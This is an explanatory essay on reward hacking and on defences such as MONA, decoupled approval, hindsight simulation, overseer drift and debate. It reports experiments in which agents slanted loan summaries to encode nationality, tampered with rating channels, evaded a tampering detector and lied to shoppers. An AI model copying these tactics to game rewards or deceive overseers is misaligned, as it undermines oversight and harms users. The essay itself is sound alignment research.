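Her forecasts are wrong by 30 and 10 orders, but they favour the plan that leaves the counter alone. With the record, she makes no error about that plan, and her error about the other becomes 60 orders. The record therefore makes her more accurate about every agent that doesn't tamper with the counter, but it leads her to train this agent to do so.

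Farquhar and colleagues expect that as approval depends more on outcomes, measured reward will generally rise and safety will fall. Their rule also excludes several popular methods that automatically rate single steps by checking how each step turned out.

### The loan experiment in full

In the Loan Applications experiment, the outcome measure itself was wrong. The researchers used a computer to generate applications for a $5,000 loan. They drew each applicant's income at random between $10,000 and $100,000, then added random noise to get the expenses. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if not, then reversed 30% of these answers at random. Finally, they made every applicant with the answer "accept" Welsh and the rest English.

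Cash flow therefore predicts 70% of the correct answers, and nationality predicts 100%. A decision earns a reward of 1 if it matches the correct answer and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that goes by cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that goes by nationality can earn 1 every time. The designers want the agent to use cash flow because that is fairer, but it can get a higher measured reward by using nationality.

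The rater that penalizes hints of nationality sees only the summary. It never learns the decision, so its rating is independent of the outcome.

Over five random seeds for each method, the MONA agents earned about 0.4, as much as an agent that bases its decisions on cash flow would earn. The agents under ordinary training earned more.

To expose the slant, the researchers changed each applicant's nationality but kept the answer that counted as correct. An agent that decides by cash flow still earns a reward of 0.4 on these altered applications. One that decides purely by nationality gets every answer wrong, so its reward drops from 1 to −1. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' hardly changed.

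The ordinary agents sometimes made a summary gloomier by pointing to missing information. In one case the applicant earned $52,310 and spent $47,721, so the cash flow was positive. The agent called the expenses "substantial" and complained that the credit history and the purpose of the loan were missing. No application in the data contained either, so the agent could make this complaint whenever a gloomy summary would help. The MONA agents wrote more neutral summaries that kept to the facts in the application.

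### Six ways to arrive at an approval

The MONA paper lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They differ in how much the rating depends on what happens after the action.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What enters it | Hack that can become rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how well she could finish the task herself | The action, and her forecast of her own later steps | An action that misleads her as she reads it |
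| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | Her forecast of the agent's later steps | A plan whose profit she foresees but whose method she doesn't |
| She delegates the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | A forecast she may not understand | A hack that the forecaster sees coming and she doesn't |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward she gets | Her actual reactions to the action, and their results | A hack that the agent begins and nudges her into completing |
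| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent's own later steps, and their simulated results | Any multi-step hack that works in the simulator |
| She lets the agent finish the task for real and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | The real later rewards | Every hack that ordinary training rewards |

An overseer who uses the first method to rate a loan summary imagines using it to make the loan decision herself. If she would base the decision on cash flow, a gloomy tone doesn't make the summary more useful, so she has no reason to rate it higher for that tone. Farquhar and colleagues classify the ratings in their main experiments under the second method.

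In the fourth method, someone plays the task to the end instead of the overseer predicting how it will go. If this happens in a simulator, the approval technically satisfies outcome independence, because simulated results are not real ones. But an agent gains as much from influencing a faithful simulation of the future as from influencing the future itself. Designers should therefore include simulated consequences when they check whether approval is independent of outcomes.

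This need not rule out forecasts, even though an overseer who imagines the future is running a sort of simulation. Ngo's story of the novelist shows that a sufficiently detailed forecast can influence the overseer as the real thing would. But a forecast usually contains only what she thought of. Hacks that nobody anticipated are much more likely to work in a roll-out, which plays the episode forward and so also contains whatever she overlooked.

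With a perfect simulator, the fifth method gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator offers some protection, since the agent can't exploit anything the simulator leaves out. If a simulated office has no working mail server, for example, an agent gains nothing there from a flaw in the real server. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing but add that designers could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator. The sixth method has no benefit.

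The researchers ordered the six methods by their own judgment. They left it to others to measure, in a realistic setting, which methods best balance safety against the agent's freedom to find new strategies.

### A frozen model finishes the episode

They did test one method from the dangerous half of the list, in a variant of the loan experiment. The agent still wrote the summary, and MONA still trained it on one step at a time. But the approval now came from a roll-out. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval.

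Under this arrangement, the agent still quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the decisions again changed with the nationality. The arrangement can look safe because a slanted summary seems to need a reader who knows how to interpret the slant. The natural reader is the agent one step later, but that agent takes no part in the roll-out, so the two can't develop a code together.

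The agent didn't need a partner who knew the code, because the frozen model already responded to tone. Suppose it accepts 90% of applicants after a glowing summary and rejects 80% after a gloomy one. After a neutral summary it goes by cash flow and is right 70% of the time. (The percentages for the slanted summaries are invented.)

| Applicant | Approval of a neutral summary | Approval of a slanted summary |
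|---|---|---|
| Welsh, so "accept" is correct | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Glowing: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| English, so "reject" is correct | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Gloomy: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The agent learns by trial and error how the frozen model reacts, as it would any other fact about its environment. Myopic training doesn't stop it, because the slant now increases the agent's reward in the same step the agent writes it. The roll-out also leaves the overseer unable to see that tone produced a decision, since the reward shows only that the decision was correct.

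A further analysis suggests that ordinary training starts with the same hack. Farquhar and colleagues gave the trained agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and compared the reward from its decisions with the reward from the agents' own. With the MONA agents' neutral summaries, the frozen model earned about half as much as the agents, which had learned to make better decisions from those summaries. With summaries from early in ordinary training, it earned nearly as much as the agent, because the slant was plain enough for a reader with no special training. Later the gap widened to about the MONA level, as the agent got better at reading its own slant and changed its summaries in ways that made them less useful to the frozen model.

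A roll-out with a frozen model can reward the early, obvious slant but not a private code that only the trained agent can read. Farquhar and colleagues call the early slant a single-step hack because it needs so little coordination. Yet MONA prevented it in the main experiment, where the decision didn't affect the summary's rating. Letting the decision determine that rating turned a two-step hack into a single-step hack, so the number of steps a hack takes depends partly on how designers construct the approval.

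### Rating an action the agent did not take

Another way to keep an action's results out of its rating is to rate an action that has no results because the agent never carried it out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed this idea for agents that can interfere with the rating between the overseer and the training algorithm. At each step of *decoupled approval*:

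1. The program draws two actions independently from the agent's present policy.
2. The agent carries out the first action.
3. The overseer rates the second, as something the agent might have done in the same situation.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, according to the rating that arrives.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating channel, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating to come through. At the start, it chooses each action half of the time.

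| Action carried out | Action rated | Deserved rating | Rating that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

If the overseer always rates the action the agent just took, only the first and last rows occur. Work gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper, even though its training is myopic. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely. Work then averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and tampering averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The difference is 1, the same as it would be without tampering.

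This holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Let $k$ be the action the overseer rates, $\delta(s,k)$ its deserved rating, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. A policy gradient algorithm, which is one common way to train an agent, changes the policy $\pi$ on average by a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

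Here $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes action $k$ more likely. The last term splits into a product because $c$ depends on the action the agent carried out, and the program drew $k$ independently of that action. The second factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Tampering therefore drops out on average, even if the overseer doesn't notice it.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the rating the agent receives, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the rating is ever off by more than 10. The overseer was a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, and the researchers did not design it to punish tampering.

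| Training | Algorithm | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Q-learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action carried out | Policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | Policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that bypass the blocks | Q-learning | 6% | 14.8 |

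The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so that figure is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from myopia, at least among the agents that used Q-learning, another common algorithm, which estimates the value of each action. An agent trained on approval of its own actions did not seek out the blocks, but it tampered with them when it came across them on its way to the apples.

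The researchers also tried ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering. The agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupling needs no detector, but the evidence for it is modest. Each result is an average of only two training runs, and the simulated overseer was much better informed than a person would be.

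Decoupled approval fails against what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, an agent might plant a file that turns every rating of "plant the file" into a 10. In the earlier example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the overseer is rating tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average rating is 1 for work and $10p$ for tampering. Training then reduces tampering when $p$ is below 10% and increases it when $p$ is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of their guarantee might hold if such actions are rare enough at the start, but they didn't prove this.

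The method also doesn't correct the overseer's own mistakes. She has to read a proposed email to rate it, and a persuasive email can persuade her whether or not the agent sends it. Decoupling does help if an executed action makes her more generous towards everything, because that raises her ratings of all actions alike. But rating becomes harder, since she never sees what the action she is rating would have led to. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and leave open how to get it.

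### How much of the future the overseer may see

Hiding every result from the overseer can be impractical. An overseer who rates a click may not know what the button does until the next screen appears, so Shah advises showing her that screen. Strictly, this breaks outcome independence, because the next screen is a real consequence of the click. But the breach is small because, by Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state its action directly affects.

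The next state is a natural place to stop, because the agent hasn't acted again yet. If the overseer waits one state longer, she sees the combined effect of two actions, and the second can make the first look good. In the online shop, the screen after the first step shows that the counter now records each order twice, and the inflated total appears only after the campaign.

Even one state is too many if the agent can tamper within it. In the apple game, a thrown block corrupts the next rating. Designers who follow Shah's advice must therefore make sure no single action can change how the overseer sees its result or how the system records her rating.

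In a 2020 dispute with Shah, Ngo objected that myopic training does worse than ordinary training because the overseer can't look at an action's later effects. Shah answered that developers could record the whole episode and show it to the overseer before she rated each action. The agent would still train on one rating at a time.

Ngo replied that this defeats the purpose of myopia. Suppose the agent's first $n$ actions manipulate the overseer into thinking that the state they lead to is wonderful. If she rates the actions after seeing that state, she gives all of them higher approval, and training reinforces them. The agent no longer has to work out which early actions led to the reward, because the overseer has already done so. Shah agreed that if designers worry about manipulation over $n$ actions, they shouldn't let $n$ actions pass before the rating. He added that manipulation is only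 one of many ways rewards go wrong.

Shah also thought a fair comparison should give both methods the same information, so if rewards are given only at the end of an episode, approval should be too. Ngo accepted that delaying approval would make myopic training more competitive but also open it to manipulation. He called this compromise "semi-myopia".

A simple formula shows how little outcome dependence it can take to restore a hack. Suppose the overseer's approval is her forecast $f$ plus a weight $w$ times the later reward $g$ that she has seen:

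$$r^{A}=f+w\,g$$

At $w=0$ this is MONA, and at $w=1$ later rewards count in full. The groundwork for a hack pays as soon as $w$ times the extra reward exceeds the amount by which she prefers the honest step. In the earlier illustration with the programmer's tests, the rater's preference for varied tests was worth 0.005 and trivial tests raised the later score by 0.3. The hack would return at $w=0.005/0.3$, or about 1.7%. An overseer who disliked trivial tests a hundred times as much could ignore outcomes or count them in full without changing the result. The safe amount of outcome dependence therefore varies with the overseer's preferences and the size of the hack's payoff, and designers know neither for a hack they haven't thought of. (Heath's grid-world runs, which took up this question in 2026, were too short to answer it.)

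Shah's proposal does have an advantage that the formula leaves out. An overseer who watches the whole episode may recognize a hack she would never have predicted, such as a box in front of the camera, and mark down every step towards it. But she will also reward the steps towards any hack that fools her. Designers who trust her to recognize nearly all hacks may prefer Shah's proposal, but MONA is for cases where they don't have that trust.

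### The case for hindsight

A more fundamental objection is that forecasts also depend on the agent. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that asking people to rate an answer before they know its results rewards whatever makes them expect good results. A shopping chatbot can raise its ratings by exaggerating a product's strengths and leaving out its faults, because customers rate it before the product arrives.

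Their remedy is *hindsight simulation*. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates how the purchase turns out. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation. The simulation can contain errors, but if the simulating model isn't shown the conversation, the chatbot can't bias it toward a favorable outcome.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in an artificial shop. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 gets 0.8.

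A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the outcomes. When Llama-2-7B simulated them instead, the utility was still 0.12, so the method doesn't seem to need a very accurate simulator.

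The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on the newer Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
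| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart before they knew the outcome. This is strong evidence that ratings given without knowing the outcome can reward deception within one conversation, which is the weakness that MONA relies on other methods to fix.

The evidence on flattery in the narrow sense is weaker. On a separate test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the score was 68.5% before this training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight. The change with hindsight is in the right direction but small. Hindsight mostly stopped the chatbot from making false claims about products, which an outcome can reveal, but it is less clear how an outcome would reveal flattery.

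Liang and colleagues also prove that more hindsight is better, given an evaluator who understands what she sees. If she sees $N$ steps of the outcome, her estimate of the difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. But if the agent can influence those steps, each one she sees is also one more thing it can gain from controlling. The proof leaves this out because it takes what the evaluator sees as a true record of what happened.

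Farquhar and colleagues replied that sycophancy is a single-step hack, but they are concerned with multi-step hacks, which hindsight can encourage. They cite the frozen model in the loan experiment as an example. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to rely on forecasts and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer better assistance.

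Liang and colleagues want the rating to be independent of what the agent says about the future, while Farquhar and colleagues want it to be independent of how the agent changes the future. In the shop, the hindsight rating is independent of both, because no chatbot can change a television's resolution and the outcome measures what the customer needs. In the loan experiment, the outcome measure was biased, and the agent's tone swayed the model that made the decision. Hindsight therefore works well for a short consultation whose results anyone can check, but poorly for an agent that goes on to handle what happens afterwards.

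Extending the shop scenario could test this. Suppose the same chatbot also answered the customer's complaint a week later, and the evaluator saw only whether the customer returned the television. If she based her ratings on that outcome, the chatbot could benefit from making a false claim in the first conversation by learning to talk customers out of returns in the second. If she based them on a forecast made after the first conversation, the second would not raise the false claim's rating, but she would have to catch the claim herself.

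## Overseers who learn from past results

An overseer who rates every action before seeing its results still sees those results later, and she will remember them when she rates similar actions. Suppose an agent installs order counters for a series of online shops, and she rates each counter on the day the agent installs it. One design counts every order twice, so the shops that use it report excellent sales. By the tenth shop, she trusts that design and rates it highly.

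The tenth rating has outcome independence, because nothing that happens in the tenth shop can change it. The agent still influenced the rating through the earlier shops, where its counters produced the sales figures that changed the overseer's mind.

### Trusting what has worked before

Christiano described this problem in an online discussion about designing rewards. Overseers sometimes expect an action to turn out well only because similar actions did. Christiano thought overseers can't simply avoid this reasoning, because their agents would then be less competitive. But if they use it, the risks of judging by results can arise even when an overseer never sees the results of the action she is rating.

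He had in mind actions whose benefits are easy to observe but hard to explain, and he suspected that people rely on them heavily. Bakers, for example, used yeast for thousands of years without knowing why it makes bread rise. But if an overseer approves of an action just because it worked, the agent may again know something she doesn't, such as why the action only seemed to work.

Christiano's questioner doubted that the problem had much to do with overseeing an agent. Someone protecting her own computer network might try several defences, one of which happens to stop her detector from reporting attacks. Because she sees no more attacks, she uses that defence everywhere, though no agent has misled her. The questioner also found a tension in Christiano's position. Christiano had said that people who make their own sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, which isn't true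 of people who go by what worked before.

The questioner is right that the mistake doesn't require an agent, but training makes it much more likely. If one defence in a thousand silences the detector, a person who tries five has a 0.5% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. Christiano had made an exception for this case, saying that very powerful searches are scary for the same reason.

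Filan's remarks on computer Go illustrate both the value and the risk of learning from past results. People learned from watching AI programs play that some of their beliefs about openings were wrong, and a rater who refused to learn from those games would still be marking down good openings. But modern programs rate move 37 as good without rating all of AlphaGo's other strange moves as good. A player who trusted every strange move because AlphaGo won would have learned some bad ones. Go players can later check moves with a stronger program, but overseers of most other tasks have no equivalent.

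### Five rounds to a hack

A small model shows how fast an overseer's trust can shift. (The model and its numbers are invented, as are the other calculations in this section.) Honest behaviour has a measured reward of 0.7, and the overseer rates it at 0.7. A hack has a measured reward of 1.0, but it looks odd to her, so she first rates it at 0.5. After each round of training she looks at the results, and if they include the hack, she moves her rating of it a tenth of the way towards its measured reward. After $n$ such rounds the rating is

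$$q_n = 1 - 0.5\times 0.9^{\,n}$$

| Rounds in which she sees the hack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the hack | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.672 | 0.705 |
| Rating of honest behaviour | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The hack overtakes honest behaviour after five rounds, and from then on MONA trains the agent to use it. The overseer never rates an action by that action's own results.

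Disliking the hack more at the start only delays this. If she first rates it at 0.1, it overtakes after 11 rounds. If she starts at 0.5 but moves her rating only a hundredth of the way each time, it takes 51. An overseer who gives a small fixed weight to an action's own later reward can still reject a hack for good if she dislikes it enough. But if she learns from one episode to the next, each new result adds to the effect of the old ones on her rating, so her dislike eventually wears away.

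This can happen only if she sees the hack, and MONA makes the hack rarer as long as she rates it below honest behaviour. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 episodes per round and training halves the frequency of the hack each time. If the agent starts by trying the hack once in a thousand episodes, she can expect to see it 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times in all, which is too few for it to overtake honest behaviour in her ratings. If the agent starts at once in twenty, she sees about fifty hacks in the first round and still about three in the fifth, so the hack usually overtakes when expected.

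Lindner told Filan that in some experiments MONA also shaped exploration. The agent found good first steps more easily, and then explored more from the states they led to. That should make hacks whose first step the overseer rates badly rarer still. But if she watches an agent under ordinary training succeed with a hack, she may approve of it the first time a MONA agent tries it.

### Memory within an episode

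In a long task, the overseer sees how step 3 turned out before she rates step 9. If the agent installs the double-counting design at step 3 and the sales figures look excellent, she will probably rate the same design higher at step 9.

MONA doesn't reward the agent at step 3 for changing the overseer's mind, because her higher rating at step 9 counts only towards step 9. The change in her judgment is a side effect, but it still affects training, since the agent learns that after one successful counter of this kind, a second one earns high approval.

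Designers can't simply forbid this kind of memory, because overseers also need it to correct their own mistakes. In the restaurant example, the MONA author expected the overseer not to approve clicking "Menu" again straight away, and pointed out that the overseer can see the episode's history. An overseer without that history might approve clicking "Menu" every time the agent went back.

### Retraining the approval model

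When developers retrain an approval model on data that include the results of the agent's past actions, the model can learn to approve of whatever preceded high rewards. As with a human overseer who remembers past results, the agent has no incentive to plan for this, since each action gets only the rating that the model gives at the time. But developers can train an approval model on thousands of results at once, so its judgment can shift further than a person's would.

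We can extend Theorem C.4, where approval is an expert's value function, to repeated retraining. Suppose developers measure how much reward the improved agent earns from each state, use those values as approval in the next round of training, and repeat. This is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that ends with the best possible policy for the measured reward. If that policy is a hack, the agent will learn it even if every round is myopic.

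Suppose a hack takes three steps and gives a reward of 1.0 at the third. The agent can give up the hack and do the task honestly at any time, but it gets less reward the later it switches. The first overseer assumes the agent will go back to honest work after the current step.

| Agent's position | Value of turning to honest work | Rating of the hack's next step, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
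| Start | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| One step into the hack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two steps into the hack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In round 1 the agent learns only to finish a hack that is one step from earning the reward. The developers see that agents in that position earn 1.0, so in round 2 the approval model gives 1.0 to the step that leads to it. By round 3 the approval model also gives 1.0 to the first step, and the agent carries out the whole hack. A hack of twelve steps would take twelve rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps in much the same way, but here the developers do it by retraining the approval model.

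The table assumes that every position comes up in training, which favors the hack. An agent that starts out behaving honestly may rarely get two steps into a hack, and then the developers have no results to learn from.

The outcome also depends on how developers label the results. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the approval model learned from past results that somebody had already labelled as intended or hacked. If the labels had been the measured scores, the model would have learned that blocking the camera leads to more points.

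Developers already retrain reward models to stop hacks they have noticed. Farquhar and colleagues say that this assumes that the overseer can tell when something went wrong, that a fix exists which doesn't break the agent, that developers can replace the agent, and that they can do all this before serious harm occurs. If the overseer misses a hack, it stays in the training data as a success, and retraining makes the approval model worse.

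### Choosing between training runs

Even if the overseer never changes her mind, results can affect which agent the developers release. Developers usually train several agents with different settings and keep the one that does best. Suppose they train ten under MONA, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a hack that raises its measured reward from 0.7 to 1.0. The chance that at least one does so is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the developers release the agent with the highest measured reward, that is also their chance of releasing one that hacks, compared with 5% if they had trained only one agent.

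*Non-myopia stories*, an online essay about how an AI might come to care about more than its current training episode, describes a stronger version. A hundred agents collect stamps, and each gets a reward at the end of each day for that day's stamps. Every 50 days, the developers replace the 50 worst agents with copies of the 50 best. The daily training gives an agent no reason to prepare for tomorrow, but agents that do prepare collect more stamps over the 50 days, so they survive. The essay cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding such an outer loop sometimes made agents non-myopic. A Q-learner with no outer loop also became non-myopic, so the choice of algorithm may matter too.

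Here too, the gradient updates in a MONA run don't reward an agent for later results, but the selection between runs does, because it selects agents by their total score, which MONA leaves out of training.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Non-myopia stories* treats engineers' tuning as a weak outer loop and leaves open whether it selects strongly enough to produce non-myopic agents. Picking the best of ten runs supplies at most 3.3 bits of information, which is far too little to build a complicated hack from scratch but enough to pick out one that a run found by accident. The effect accumulates if each project starts from the previous winner. The MONA team avoided some of this pressure by choosing settings that let both methods work, without tuning them to a specific quantity.

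Discarding agents that fail a safety check causes a related problem. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Similarly, if developers discard every run in which the monitor finds a hack and release the highest scorer among the rest, they select for hacks that the monitor misses.

### What it costs to stop the drift

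The simplest remedy is to freeze the overseer. The MONA team used frozen models as raters in its language model experiments. In the five-round example, freezing would keep the hack at 0.5 permanently, but it would do the same to any excellent new strategy that the overseer underrates. A frozen model also never corrects its errors, so the agent can keep exploiting the same error. Developers can't freeze a person, but they can keep results from her by having one team rate actions and another study the outcomes. Even with a frozen overseer, developers can still choose between runs by their results.

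A frozen overseer also falls behind the agent. Christiano's questioner suggested that the overseer lacks the agent's memory of past training data and could be given access to it. Christiano replied that even then, there would be no guarantee that she would use the data as effectively as the agent does. This gap should matter less for slow effects. Christiano has pointed out elsewhere that no agent can learn by trial and error what its actions do over 40 years. Any overseer, frozen or not, has to forecast such effects because the results arrive too late for her to learn from.

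Developers could instead let the overseer learn only from results that the agent did not produce, such as the sales of shops that people set up before the agent existed. The agent then cannot affect what she learns. Results from the agent's earlier versions don't qualify, since training carried their habits forward. However, she would have no records of strategies that only the agent has tried, and those are the strategies for which she would most want them. The old records can also mislead her if some of those shops also counted orders twice. But nobody searched through thousands of counters to find the ones that would mislead her, so she should meet such cases less often.

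An overseer could also let good results raise a rating only when somebody understands why the action worked. If she asks why the new counter's shops sell so much, she would probably compare the orders with the parcels shipped and find the double counting. Under this rule she would give up actions like the baker's use of yeast, at least until somebody explains them. She would also need a standard for what counts as understanding. Christiano was unsure what it would mean to accept only actions we understand, because any action has many consequences that we understand and many that we don't. And if the overseer gets her explanation from the agent, it may be persuasive but false.

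Besides demanding a reason to raise a rating, the overseer should lower one only if the average result is bad or if she understands what went wrong. She sees honest behaviour far more often than the hack, so she also sees more bad results from honest behaviour. Suppose honest work earns 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, for the same average of 0.7. If only the bad results change her rating, each moving it a tenth of the way to 0.4, it falls below 0.5 after 11 of them. The hack is then rated higher, although its own rating hasn't changed.

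Investigating every change would take a lot of work, so developers could keep a frozen copy of the approval model and compare its ratings with those of the updated one. In the five-round example, the ratings differ by 0.095 after the second round and by 0.136 after the third. If developers paused the updates and investigated whenever the difference reached 0.1, they would catch the hack two rounds before it overtakes. This rule would also flag good strategies that the old model underrated, and somebody would have to find out why they work before the agent could learn them.

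## What AI assistance adds to the overseer's foresight and resistance

A person who rates actions without help will fall behind an improving agent, even if developers let her learn from its results. AI assistants might keep her ahead, even of an agent that outperforms every unaided person, because she can spend far longer rating an action than the agent spends choosing it. Similarly, a board of specialists can spend a week reviewing a decision that a surgeon made in a minute. The board may judge the decision well even if none of its members could have operated as well, though it could never replace the surgeon. An overseer with a hundred assistants may need hours to rate one action, but training on her ratings lets the agent benefit from her judgment while acting at its own speed.

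Shah described amplification and debate this way in his dispute with Ngo. The agent can be superhuman as long as it is less capable than the overseer and her assistants together. If it surpasses them, developers have to hope that what it learned from her ratings carries over to actions she can't judge. Shah saw little reason to expect myopic training to do better at that than ordinary training.

Slow ratings are expensive, but Christiano thought the cost acceptable if the overseer rates few enough actions. An overseer who costs ten times as much to run as the agent should rate fewer than a tenth of the agent's actions. If she costs a hundred times as much and rates one action in a thousand, she adds about 10% to the cost of running the agent. A cheaper approval model can learn to predict her ratings and rate the remaining actions.

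### Three ways to rate one step

An agent that runs a hospital's computer systems might propose moving the appointment records to a new database on Saturday night. The overseer has to rate this step before the agent takes it.

*Amplification* strengthens her by letting her consult many copies of a model. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a human who answers a question with access to a model $M$. Applied to the hospital, it works like this:

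1. The overseer splits "How useful is this step?" into smaller questions, such as which other programs read the old records and how long it would take to switch back.
2. Copies of the model answer them, splitting them further where necessary.
3. She combines the answers into a rating, and training reinforces the step for that rating alone.
4. The improved model supplies her assistants for the next round.

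Hubinger calls this version *approval-based amplification*, because $M$ learns to maximize the approval of $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. He notes that the approval is a single-step reward, so it suits a myopic agent. But the overseer's assistants have themselves learned to win an overseer's approval, and that overseer consulted older models. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about this tree of models, since any model in it might have learned to game the approval it was trained on.

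*Debate* sets AI systems to argue opposite sides before a judge. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one commenter sketched how debate could supply MONA's approval for a language model that reasons over many steps:

1. A human rater gets a problem, its intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far, and two possible next steps.
2. Two AI debaters argue over which step is better until the rater is convinced.
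3. She chooses a step. A leap she can't follow should lose to a series of steps she can, even if the leap is correct.
4. A judge model learns to imitate her choices, and the debaters learn to convince the judge model.
5. An approval model learns from the judge's scores and rates the agent's steps in MONA training.
6. The human keeps rating new cases as the AI systems improve.

A debater might point out that a step sounds insightful but only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens (word fragments) earlier. No human rater could keep that much text in mind. Comparing two steps also suits MONA well, since the agent learns from the order of the ratings. However, the rater in this sketch can see the intended solution, and nobody has one for the hospital.

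*AI critique* is simpler than either. One model looks for flaws in the proposed step, and the overseer checks what it finds before rating the step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses critiques as help for human raters and warns that a rater who gets the answer together with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant. An overseer who did so would add nothing to the assistant's judgment.

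Another commenter had asked whether training would simply teach the agent to "hack the judges". The commenter who wrote the sketch granted that everything depends on the human and the debaters together being hard enough to fool. This commenter thought that was fairly safe to assume for agents below superhuman level whose reasoning runs to less than a million tokens. If the reasoning were long enough or the agent intelligent enough, the rater might become so confused that her choices had nothing to do with the task. Even then, this commenter argued, an agent can win approval for the end result of weeks of work more easily than for one step.

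### The overseer must know what the agent knows

More assistants help the overseer only if they give her the knowledge she needs. Suppose the hospital's agent has learned from thousands of maintenance logs that this kind of database loses records when the clocks go back, which they do on Saturday night. If none of the overseer's assistants knows about this fault, she will still approve, even if they know far more medicine, law and accounting than the agent.

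Christiano calls the problem of meeting this need *informed oversight*. He wants an overseer who is more capable than the agent in the strong sense of knowing everything the agent knows. To rate a single step, she needs access only to whatever the agent knows that is relevant to that step.

The overseer could give a low rating to any step whose reasons she doesn't understand. Christiano objects that her understanding may never catch up with the agent's. Some actions work for reasons that are hard to discover, and her assistants may become able to discover them only once the agent is much more capable. By then, the agent's best actions will work for reasons that are even harder to discover. Under this policy, the agent would be safe from this kind of error but permanently less useful than one that can act on everything it has learned.

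Asking the agent for hints seems a natural way out, and Christiano gives two reasons why hints may not be enough.

The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad. The agent is rewarded for her approval, so training gives it no reason to point out the action's faults. A second AI that is rewarded for finding faults does have a reason to. Christiano accepts that this leads all the way to debate between AIs, and says that it leaves open whether debate works.

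His other reason is that an agent's knowledge can come from complicated regularities in its training data, which a hint can't convey. The agent might have learned from the logs to expect trouble on certain nights without learning why. A debater copied from the agent would expect the same thing and might be equally unable to explain it.

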